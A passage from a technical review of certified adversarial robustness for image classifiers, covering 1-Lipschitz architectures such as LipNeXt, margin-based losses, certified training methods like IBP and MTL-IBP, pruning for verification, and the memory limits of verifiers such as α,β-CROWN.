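2. They scale what remains by the learning rate, which gives a small skew-symmetric matrix A.
3. They multiply the weights by the exponential of A. Since the exponential is orthogonal and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, the weights stay on the set.

A short approximation of the exponential is enough when A is small. If the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, LipNeXt keeps only I + A + A²/2, and the first omitted term is at most about 0.00002. For larger A it keeps one or two more terms, and it computes the full exponential only when the size is 1 or above. The SOC layers of 2021 also truncate the exponential, but they need more terms because they apply it to the whole weight matrix, which isn't small.

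Small errors still add up over thousands of updates, so LipNeXt replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data. It also uses an existing method called Lookahead, which returns the weights to their earlier values every few updates and then applies half of the combined step taken since. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the end-of-pass replacement and to 72.4% without Lookahead.

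The network has no convolutions. At each position in the image it holds a long list of numbers, called channels, and a block processes them as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell the positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and the same share to the right, up and down. The other three quarters stay in place.
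4. Undo the mixing with the transpose of R.
5. Mix the channels again with another orthogonal matrix and add a constant.
6. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

None of these steps can move two inputs further apart. Adding a constant and multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserve the distance between them, as does shifting, which only rearranges numbers. Taking absolute values can only preserve or reduce it. So each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does a stack of 32 blocks.

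Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only when its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so this class of convolutions offers no alternative to the shift. Without the shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 53.6%, because the blocks could no longer combine information from different parts of the image. Shifting all the channels also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%.

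The design makes large networks practical to train. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, one pass through ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters and 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion. LipNeXt is faster partly because it can train with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's complex arithmetic requires about as much computation as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

### Why the loss has to reward margins

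A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have useless certificates. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, the usual choice for these networks, an image is certified only if its top score exceeds the second-highest by more than √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, rewards confidence in the right class, which isn't the same as distance from the decision boundary.

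Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, make the difference visible by training the same constrained network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy while varying the Lipschitz constant it may have:

| Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| No limit | 93.0% | none available |

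Scaling up a finished network's scores doesn't improve its certificates, but the training loss depends only on the scores. With a Lipschitz constant of 128, an image just 0.05 from the boundary can have a score gap of 9, which means near certainty, so the loss barely pushes the boundary further away. With a constant of 1, the same gap would require a distance of 6.4, which most photographs can't reach. Training therefore keeps pushing the boundary away from every image, which lowers clean accuracy.

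Researchers now control this trade-off through the loss. A common method subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so that score has to exceed the others by at least the offset. A second setting, the temperature, controls how quickly the reward for extra margin fades. When Chiron and colleagues raised the offset from 0 to 3 in their own training method, clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%, and certified accuracy rose from 34.5% to 63.1%. The GloRo loss adds a "don't know" class, which scores highest whenever the margin is too small for the target radius. LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss, which sets the offset separately for each wrong class.

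Lai and colleagues argue that a constrained network has only a limited capacity for margins, so the loss must also distribute that capacity among images. They found that an earlier loss, which rewarded larger margins without limit, had gradients that could jump abruptly and overwhelm the rest of the training signal. Their loss gives less reward for images that are already far from the boundary, which leaves more capacity for the others.

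### Progress on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues compare their results with those of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. These are the scores on CIFAR-10 at 36/255:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| Matrix exponential, SOC (2021) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% |
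| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |

LiResNet is an earlier design from the same group at Carnegie Mellon. It estimates each block's Lipschitz constant during training and penalises large ones. The generated images come from a diffusion model and supplement the 50,000 real training images.

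Certified accuracy rose by 20 points in five years, and clean accuracy by 18. The best clean score, 92.7%, is close to the 92.95% that Chiron and colleagues got from a ResNet-18, a small standard network. But the ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and was trained without generated images, whereas the constrained network needed those images and some 45 times as many parameters. The best ordinary models, which are first trained on much larger image collections, exceed 99%.

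Most of the gain in certified accuracy since 2021 seems to come from the overall architecture, the loss, network size and data, rather than from better orthogonal layers. When Lai and colleagues trained networks of 59 to 83 million parameters with generated images, using seven kinds of constrained layer, certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layers of 2021 reached 77.7%, within a point of block reflectors. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), an earlier study by Prach, Brau and two colleagues, also found that methods needing very different amounts of computing resources reached similar certified accuracy.

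The radius is also small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean change of 36/255 moves each one by about two thirds of a brightness step. At three times that radius, 108/255, the best network trained without generated images is still AOL from 2022, with 49.0% certified accuracy against 45.9% for the smaller LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues note that this comes with lower clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy at smaller radii. Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 to 43.3%. With them, the larger network reached 54.9%, so increasing size without adding data seems to raise accuracy at small radii and lower it at large ones.

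### ImageNet and the scaling claim

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and more than a million training images, is where constrained networks have done worst. Hu and colleagues report these results:

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radius 36/255** | | | |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
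| BRONet, 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| **Radius 1** | | | |
| LiResNet, 51 million | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

CoCa, an ordinary model from Google, reached 91.0% in 2022. That is 34 points above LipNeXt's best clean score and 50 points above its score at radius 1. Part of the difference is data, because CoCa trained on billions of extra images. But AlexNet got about 59% in 2012 with 60 million parameters, training on ImageNet alone. By clean accuracy, a 1-Lipschitz network with two billion parameters is therefore roughly fourteen years behind ordinary networks, although AlexNet's answers carry no guarantee.

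A radius of 1 on ImageNet is comparable to 36/255 on CIFAR-10 because an ImageNet picture, at the usual size, contains 49 times as many colour values. Spread evenly, either change moves each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. So for small changes to the whole picture, the 22.4% on ImageNet is the figure to compare with 81.7% on CIFAR-10.

Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt's results keep improving with size. To test this more cheaply, they trained it on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, they raised the width (the number of channels) from 1,024 to 4,096:

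| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each row has about twice as many parameters as the one above, and each doubling adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy. There is no sign of a plateau over this range, which supports the claim. The gains from added depth, however, do level off. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but it was only 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers did best.

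At 1.8 points per doubling in network size, going from 30% to 60% would take about 17 more doublings, or a network roughly 100,000 times larger. On the full ImageNet, the last doubling, from one to two billion parameters, added only 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. BRONet gained 3.1 points from generated images alone, which put the 86-million-parameter network ahead of the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt at 36/255. Nobody has reported ImageNet results for LipNeXt with generated images.

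### The appetite for data

A guarantee may need so much more data because robustness can be much harder to learn from examples, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves using an artificial task. The paper also argues that accuracy and robustness can go together, since people are both accurate and robust at recognising objects.

Suppose each input consists of 23 numbers. The first 22 are each 1 or −1 at random, and a secret rule assigns one of two classes to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last number is 0.001 for one class and −0.001 for the other. A classifier that uses the last number is always right and can be learned from a few examples. But an attacker can erase that number with a change of 0.001, so a robust classifier has to rely on the secret rule. A training set the size of CIFAR-10's covers only about 1% of the combinations,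 and on the rest the classifier can do no better than chance. A full table of the combinations and their classes would be a perfectly robust classifier, but no learning method can find it without exponentially more examples.

Photographs don't follow a random rule, so the theorem shows only that the problem is possible. Prach and Lampert add evidence that a milder version of it occurs with real images. When they kept only the directions in which the images vary very little, which a robust classifier can't rely on, ordinary classifiers still did well. An ordinary network can therefore use faint clues that a robust one has to ignore. They also found that constrained networks can fit their training images robustly, so the problem is generalizing to new images.

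This is a change from *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), in which the same two researchers still thought that fitting the training data was generally the bigger challenge. Lai and colleagues also blame limited capacity. Each explanation may be right for different datasets. On CIFAR-10, a larger LipNeXt without extra data did worse at large radii, a known sign of too little data. On ImageNet, the networks keep improving with size alone, which suggests that they are still too small for the task.

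Prach and Lampert measured how training set size affects certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Brau and colleagues, each doubling of the set added about 5 points. At that rate, the 7.7 points that BRONet gained from generated images are about what tripling the number of real images would add. Brau and colleagues doubt that more data will keep helping indefinitely.

Computation may run out sooner than data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images and yields no certificates. Their best CIFAR-10 model used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and it withstood attacks on 74% of test images. They expect this figure to level off at around 90%, and their scaling law predicts that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more. That is 100,000 times the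 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The estimate is a billionfold extrapolation that assumes today's methods, so it is a poor guide to what a better method would need. But with today's methods, even unproven robustness on small images in ten classes seems to need a very large amount of computation.

### Certifiers that certify too much

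The scores above are reliable only if the programs that compute them are correct. Tobler and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to build a certifier that is itself proven correct, and in the process found exploitable errors in the reference software for GloRo. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which that software certified a model as robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Attacks still found adversarial examples within that radius.

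One weakness, which also affects other methods, is that many programs estimate a spectral norm by power iteration. This procedure repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how fast the vector grows, and its estimate approaches the true norm from below. For example, suppose a matrix doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged, and the starting vector has components 0.1 and 1 in those directions. The first estimate is 1.01, and after four rounds it is 1.47, although the true norm is 2. A certificate divides by this number, so stopping there would make the radius 36% too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above, so stopping early can only make the radius too small.

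LipNeXt avoids power iteration, but Brau and colleagues warn that its low-precision arithmetic makes the guarantee depend on rounding throughout training. If rounding let each of 32 layers stretch its input by half a percent too much, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.17 instead of 1. Researchers could check by recomputing the norms of the finished weights at high precision, with a method that never underestimates them.

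### What would show the gap closing

LipNeXt's scaling tables include no unconstrained network, so they can't show whether the compute multiplier is falling. Testing that would require ordinary networks of several sizes, trained on the same data. If the size ratio at equal clean accuracy shrank as the networks grew, the gap would be closing. For CIFAR-10, the only estimate is the rough factor of 45 above, which comes from a single accuracy level and unequal data. For ImageNet, there is no estimate, because no constrained network has yet matched AlexNet's accuracy.

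The experiment should cover several radii, because certified accuracy can improve at 36/255 without improving at 108/255. It should also use a certifier that may understate robustness but does not overstate it.

Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work, and this would be the most informative next step. If each doubling of the training data also added 5 points on ImageNet, which nobody has checked, eight doublings would raise certified accuracy at 36/255 from 41% to about 81%. That would require some 330 million images, far fewer than CoCa used. If certified accuracy stalled well below 81% even with larger networks, a shortage of data could no longer explain the gap, and the constraint itself would be the likelier cause.

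## Training networks so that a verifier can handle them

A small change to any input can only slightly change a 1-Lipschitz network's output. A less drastic approach keeps an ordinary architecture, trains the neurons to behave predictably around realistic inputs, and leaves the proof to a separate verifier such as α,β-CROWN. Researchers mostly use this approach for changes measured in the maximum norm, where every pixel may change at once, so the total change can be large. Shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, twelve times the radius of 36/255 at which researchers usually compare 1-Lipschitz networks.

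### Keeping neurons stable

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, showed that a verifier can do badly on a network that wasn't trained to be easy to verify. They trained a small MNIST digit classifier on adversarial examples. With an hour per image, the verifier proved the classifier robust at a radius of 0.1 on only 19 of the first 100 test images.

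The large numbers of weights and unstable ReLUs slowed the verifier down. Xiao and colleagues first reduced the number of weights. They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights towards zero, and then deleted every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude. The verifier then proved 89% of the test images robust with two minutes per image, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points to 99.0%.

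The penalty also narrows the range of each neuron. If every input to a neuron can shift by at most 0.1, the neuron's weighted sum can shift by at most 0.1 times the sum of its absolute weights. With weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the most it can shift is 0.08. A narrower range is less likely to include zero, where the ReLU switches.

For the ReLUs, they wrote a penalty that targets stability directly. Let l and u be a neuron's lowest and highest possible values before the ReLU, over all allowed changes to the image. The neuron is stable if l and u have the same sign. A penalty that only checked the signs would be useless for training, because it stays constant until a sign flips, so the gradient gives no direction. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute:

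penalty = −tanh(1 + u × l)

The penalty uses tanh, a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A neuron that ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 gets a penalty of −0.96, one that ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 gets −0.74, and one that ranges from −2 to 2 gets almost +1. Training lowers the total penalty, which pushes neurons' ranges to one side of zero. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which overestimates the number of unstable neurons, but lowering the overestimate also lowers the true number.

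On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, a strong version of the penalty left the network with 16% as many unstable ReLUs and made the verifier 65 times faster, but the network lost one point of accuracy. Milder versions reduced accuracy by less than half a point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster at the three radii tested.

CIFAR-10 was harder, with a speed-up of only 1.6 to 3.7 times. At 8/255 the penalty raised certified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3%, but clean accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 40.5%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. One possible reason is that a network is linear on any set of inputs over which all its ReLUs are stable. A penalty that removes all instability therefore makes the network linear around each image, which may be harmless for digits but reduce accuracy on photographs.

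On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a larger network withstood slightly more attacks than the small one (93.3% against 92.1%), but the verifier certified far fewer images (59.6% against 80.7%) because it ran more slowly on the larger network.

Later methods have the same aim. Neuron behaviour consistency (AAAI 2025) trains each neuron to stay either on or off across nearby inputs. A fast verifier's loose bounds often leave it without an answer, so *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2023) generates "verification-friendly" versions of networks for which those bounds are good enough.

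### Pruning

Engineers often prune networks, deleting the least important weights after training, to save memory and computing time. Pruning might also make verification easier, since it leaves fewer connections to analyse. *Verification of Neural Networks: Enhancing Scalability through Pruning* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) found that it did for some combinations of pruning method and verifier.

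How much to prune seems to depend on the task. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to sort by whether they showed frost. They deleted 10% to 80% of the weights in the convolutional layers, smallest first, and retrained each network until it was back at 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84% on Mars. Then α,β-CROWN had five minutes for each of 100 images per network. The table gives the average number of images it proved robust, with the standard deviation across the ten networks:

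| Weights deleted | MNIST, radius 0.007 | Mars, radius 0.0003 | Mars, radius 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that deleting 40–50% of the weights works best for MNIST and 70–80% for Mars, and they call for research into why the two differ. The benefits are less certain than this suggests. On MNIST, deleting 40% of the weights let the verifier certify about five more images, but networks that differed only in their random starting point typically varied by nearly thirty. On Mars, heavy pruning has a clearer benefit at the smallest radius but none at the largest. The firmest result is that heavy pruning made the MNIST networks much harder to verify, even though their accuracy was unchanged.

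The radii are also tiny. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, a radius of 0.007 is less than two brightness steps, and 0.0009 is about a quarter of one. Xiao and colleagues certified 94% of MNIST images at fourteen times the larger radius. Their networks were different, but the gap suggests pruning can't replace training for robustness.

A proof about a pruned network doesn't automatically cover the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition under which it does. Suppose that for every allowed input, each of the pruned network's scores is within τ of the original's. The correct class's lead over its closest rival can then differ between the networks by at most 2τ, because one score may be τ lower and the other τ higher. If the pruned network's lead never falls below 0.7 and τ is 0.2, the original's lead never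 falls below 0.3, so it also classifies every allowed input correctly. But proving that τ holds for every allowed input is itself a verification problem that involves the original network.

### Putting worst-case bounds into training

Adversarial training improves robustness but doesn't guarantee it. At each step, a program follows the gradient to alter each training image in a way that increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. This search can miss the worst alteration. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten digit for which this kind of attack fails, but an exhaustive search finds an altered version that the network classifies as a two.

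Adversarial training therefore underestimates the worst case. Certified training overestimates it. The version that Gowal and colleagues introduced, interval bound propagation or IBP, works as follows for each training image:

1. Give every pixel a range, from its value minus the radius to its value plus the radius.
2. Pass the ranges through the network. In a linear layer, the midpoints go through as usual, and the half-widths go through with every weight replaced by its absolute value. For a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the range.
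3. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class.
4. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss from these worst-case scores, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the right one a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1, for an ordinary loss of 0.13. If the ranges are 1.5 to 4.5 for the right class and 0 to 2 for the wrong one, then in the worst case the right class scores 1.5 and the wrong one 2, and the loss is 0.97. Training can reduce this worst-case loss by widening the gap between the scores or by narrowing the ranges, and a verifier can handle a network with narrow ranges.

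The ranges widen from layer to layer, so in a new network they would become huge and training would fail. The usual remedy is to start with a few rounds of ordinary training and then increase the radius gradually from zero. Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes through the data for this phase. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened it by choosing starting weights that keep the ranges from growing too large.

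### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Intervals give loose bounds, so an obvious improvement would be to train with tighter ones. CROWN, a 2018 method on which α,β-CROWN builds, replaces each neuron's range with two linear functions of the network's input, one below the neuron's value and one above it. These functions preserve information about which neurons depend on the same inputs. In the earlier example, where intervals gave an upper limit of 0.4 for a sum that never exceeds 0.2, CROWN finds exactly 0.2 without splitting the inputs into cases.

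Yet networks trained purely with such linear bounds have consistently done worse than those trained with intervals, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). One explanation the paper cites is a finding by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, CROWN needs a straight line that stays below the ReLU. A common rule picks y = x if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below, and y = 0 otherwise. If the range is about −1 to 1, a minute change in the weights can switch which line the rule picks, and the line's value at the bottom of the range then jumps between −1 and 0. Gradient descent copes badly with such jumps, which interval bounds avoid because they change smoothly.

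Mao and colleagues showed that interval training also changes the network itself, so that the crude interval bounds, which are loose for an ordinary network, come much closer to the true ranges.

One exception to this pattern is CROWN-IBP, a hybrid from 2020 that uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds only for the output. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) carefully tuned this hybrid and plain interval training on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the hybrid reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, against 69.2% and 56.0% for plain intervals. At 8/255, its clean accuracy was a point and a half higher, but its certified accuracy was about a point lower. Tighter bounds seem to help when the ranges are already narrow.

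### Between attack and proof

Interval training at full strength makes a network easy to verify but leaves it with low clean accuracy. Adversarial training gives higher accuracy but produces networks that verifiers can hardly handle. The most successful recent methods combine the two.

SABR (2023) runs an attack to find a harmful version of the image, then computes interval bounds for a small box around that version instead of for all allowed changes. Starting with narrower ranges keeps them narrower through the network. A setting τ between 0 and 1 controls the size of the box.

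MTL-IBP (2024) computes both losses and mixes them:

loss = α × interval loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

In the example above, suppose an attack brings the scores to 2.6 and 1.4. The adversarial loss is then 0.26, and with α = 0.01 the mixed loss is 0.27. A small share of the interval loss is often enough to keep the network verifiable. Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

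Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust. Any certificate is still valid, because it comes from a sound verifier that checks the network after training.

Melis and colleagues, at Queen's University Belfast, changed the adversarial half. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the clean image, instead of training it on the correct label. The usual loss keeps pushing the correct class's score further ahead without limit, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2.

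The teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture, so comparing them separates the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to making it provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher had 88.7% clean accuracy and withstood strong attacks on 72.4% of test images, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The student was certified on 65.1% of images, with 79.2% clean accuracy and 68.4% under attack. Making robustness provable lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points at 2/255 and by 19.9 points at 8/255, from 73.6% to 53.7%.

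### Eight years on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues compared the methods of 2018, and the papers by Kaulen and colleagues and Melis and colleagues list later results. The table gives percentages of the test images:

| Year | Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ReLU stability | 61.1 | 45.9 | 40.5 | 20.3 |
| 2018 | Linear bounds | 68.3 | 53.9 | 28.7 | 21.8 |
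| 2018 | DiffAI | 62.0 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 | 54.0 | 46.3 | 33.4 |
| 2021 | IBP, shorter schedule | 66.8 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| 2023 | SABR | 79.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 35.1 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 35.4 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| 2026 | Kaulen's competition networks | 83.5 | 66.0 | 57.2 | 35.5 |

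DiffAI, another early method that puts bounds into the training loss, had a slightly easier test, with radii of 1.785/255 and 7.65/255. Its developers checked only 500 images, so its certified scores have a standard error of about two points. The last row contains the networks that Kaulen submitted to the 2026 verification competition.

At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by about ten points between 2021 and 2023, the year SABR combined attacks with intervals, and has risen by about three points since. At 8/255, it rose only from 35.0% in 2021 to 35.8% in 2026 for the standard ReLU networks. Much of that 0.8-point rise could be chance, since results had a standard deviation of up to half a point when Kaulen and colleagues trained the same network three times with different random seeds. Clean accuracy at 8/255 has improved more, by up to about eight points since 2021.

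Better verifiers would not end the stagnation. A successful attack on an image proves that the image cannot be certified, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of images that withstand attack. For AD-CERT at 8/255 that share is 36.7%, less than a percentage point above what α,β-CROWN already certifies. At 2/255 a better verifier could add at most 3.3 points. Any larger improvement has to come from more robust networks.

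SortNet is the exception at 8/255, with 40.4%. It is a 1-Lipschitz network constrained in the maximum norm, not a ReLU network. At 2/255 it trails the newer methods by about six to nine points. So a hard limit on sensitivity works better at the larger radius than training ordinary neurons to be predictable, but worse at the smaller one. AD-CERT and the networks in Kaulen and colleagues' study used only the 50,000 real training images, so their results don't include the kind of gain BRONet got from generated images.

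### Comparing whole trade-offs

Each row of the table shows one setting per radius, chosen by the method's developers or by someone who retested it. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons unreliable, because every method can give up some clean accuracy to gain certified accuracy, and developers balance the two differently. If one method reaches 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy and another reaches 78% and 64%, neither is better on both measures.

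They compared the full range of results for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the training radius. They kept the Pareto front, meaning the combinations that no other combination beat on both measures at once. Fully verifying every network would have taken too long, so the search used quick, incomplete bounds, and they ran α,β-CROWN only on the finalists.

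The older methods performed better than their published results had suggested. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published results. One reason was that later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss, which proved important in the search. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and the differences between them were modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since interval training began, and that some of the reported advances came from better tuning of the newer methods.

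At 2/255 the newer methods are better. SABR does best where clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP gives slightly stronger guarantees. The search also improved on their published results. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it found an MTL-IBP network with 39.8% clean and 30.7% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy on that benchmark, 28.2% with 40.1% clean accuracy, but they compared it with an earlier MTL-IBP result of 27.7%. The retuned MTL-IBP network has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and 0.3 points less clean accuracy.

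All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Every front was worse at 2/255, and almost every one was worse at 8/255. Some of the drop could come from training on fewer images, but a drop is also what one would expect if tuning on the test images inflates the scores.

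Deeper networks didn't help much either. In a smaller experiment at a perturbation radius of 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues varied network depth and width. A widened seven-layer network did very well, and some standard five- and seven-layer ones also reached the best Pareto fronts, but the paper names no nine-layer network that did. Kaulen and colleagues caution that a five-minute limit per image may have favoured small networks. Interval bounds loosen with depth, whereas LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound stays at 1 through 32 layers.

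### What verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won the international verification competition every year from 2021 to 2026. Parameter counts are a poor guide to what it can handle, as the 2026 benchmarks showed with their 138-million-parameter classifier and their tiny vision transformers. One practical limit is the memory of a single graphics processor, which has to hold the network's weights, the coefficients of the linear bounds and much else.

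In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) of Lomonosov Moscow State University tried to get past this limit by splitting the work across two processors, as developers do when training large language models. In their first method, each processor holds half of every matrix and does half of the calculation. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about a billion weights, this cut the memory needed on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The experiment didn't test whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful.

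For deeper networks, the method's bounds often differed from the single-processor ones, because it falls back on intervals for some of the inner neurons to avoid constant communication between the processors. On a six-layer digit classifier from the 2022 competition, the difference was as large as 792. The bounds were still valid, but far too loose to prove anything about scores that usually differ by much less.

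The other method splits only the storage. Each processor keeps half of the weights, and the two reassemble each layer's matrix just before using it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks.

The savings disappeared in complete verification, where the program splits the problem into many cases. It has to store an adjustable slope for each neuron in each case, and these slopes take up far more memory than the weights. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. A vision transformer with 75,000 parameters needed a gigabyte of memory, though its weights took only 0.3 megabytes. The largest network tested this way was a CIFAR-100 classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, and its slopes took more than 4 gigabytes. The verifier proved the property for that network from its first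 bounds, without splitting into cases.

In these experiments, verification therefore took roughly 50 to 3,000 times as much memory as the weights. Even at the lowest ratio, verifying one property of one input for a model with one terabyte of weights would take about 50 terabytes. That is the memory of several hundred high-end graphics processors, which a frontier developer could spare. Such models are out of reach for two other reasons. The bounds would have to stay tight through many more layers, including attention layers, and the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. In the worst case, where the verifier can't discard any cases early, a thousand times as much hardware lets it handle only about ten more unstable neurons.

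## What constrained networks can and cannot represent

A constrained network may lose accuracy because no setting of its weights computes a good classifier, or because training fails to find a setting that does. Accuracy gaps measured on photographs don't show which cause is responsible, but mathematicians can often determine whether the first applies by working out which functions a design can compute. The absolute value function |x|, which returns 3 for both 3 and −3, illustrates much of the answer.

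### How ReLU layers lose slope

An ordinary network can compute the absolute value with two ReLUs, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The function's Lipschitz constant is 1, because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the last layer adds two numbers. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product rule gives a looser bound of 2. The rule that Luo and colleagues prove for sums, which adds the constants of the two terms, also gives 2.

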